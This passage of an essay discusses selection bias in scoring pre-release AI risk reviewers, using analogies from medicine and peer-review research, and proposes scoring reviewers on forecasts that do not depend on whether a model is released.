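Blocked models leave a larger gap in the evidence. Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it as planned. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* points out a similar problem in medicine, where doctors cannot observe how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. Research funders often study only the projects they paid for. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 successful applications out of 2,063.

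Scoring reviewers' estimates only for released models is unfair to strict reviewers. When a reviewer raises an alarm and her colleagues agree, the company blocks the model, so her estimate is never scored. It is scored only when they disagree and the company releases the model. Her record therefore consists largely of alarms that nobody else shared, which are probably the ones where she was most often wrong.

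Checking only the cases a panel approved can also make a useful panel look useless. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the review scores of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014 and their citations seven years later. They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, and among those the scores correlated with citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

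A blocked model is rarely released later in the same form. The company may release it with stronger safeguards, or a competitor may release one with similar abilities, but a good result in either case does not show that the block was a mistake.

The company can fill part of the gap by asking reviewers to estimate the chance of events that do not depend on release, such as a second team reproducing the test results, outside testers getting past the safeguards, or better scaffolding pushing the model over an indicative threshold within three months. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 also looked three months ahead, but its answer options were too broad to score this way. If testers keep their access to blocked models, these questions will have answers for every model the panel reviews. The scores would show which reviewers predict test results well, but those reviewers may still be poor judges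 of how much harm a model would do in public use.
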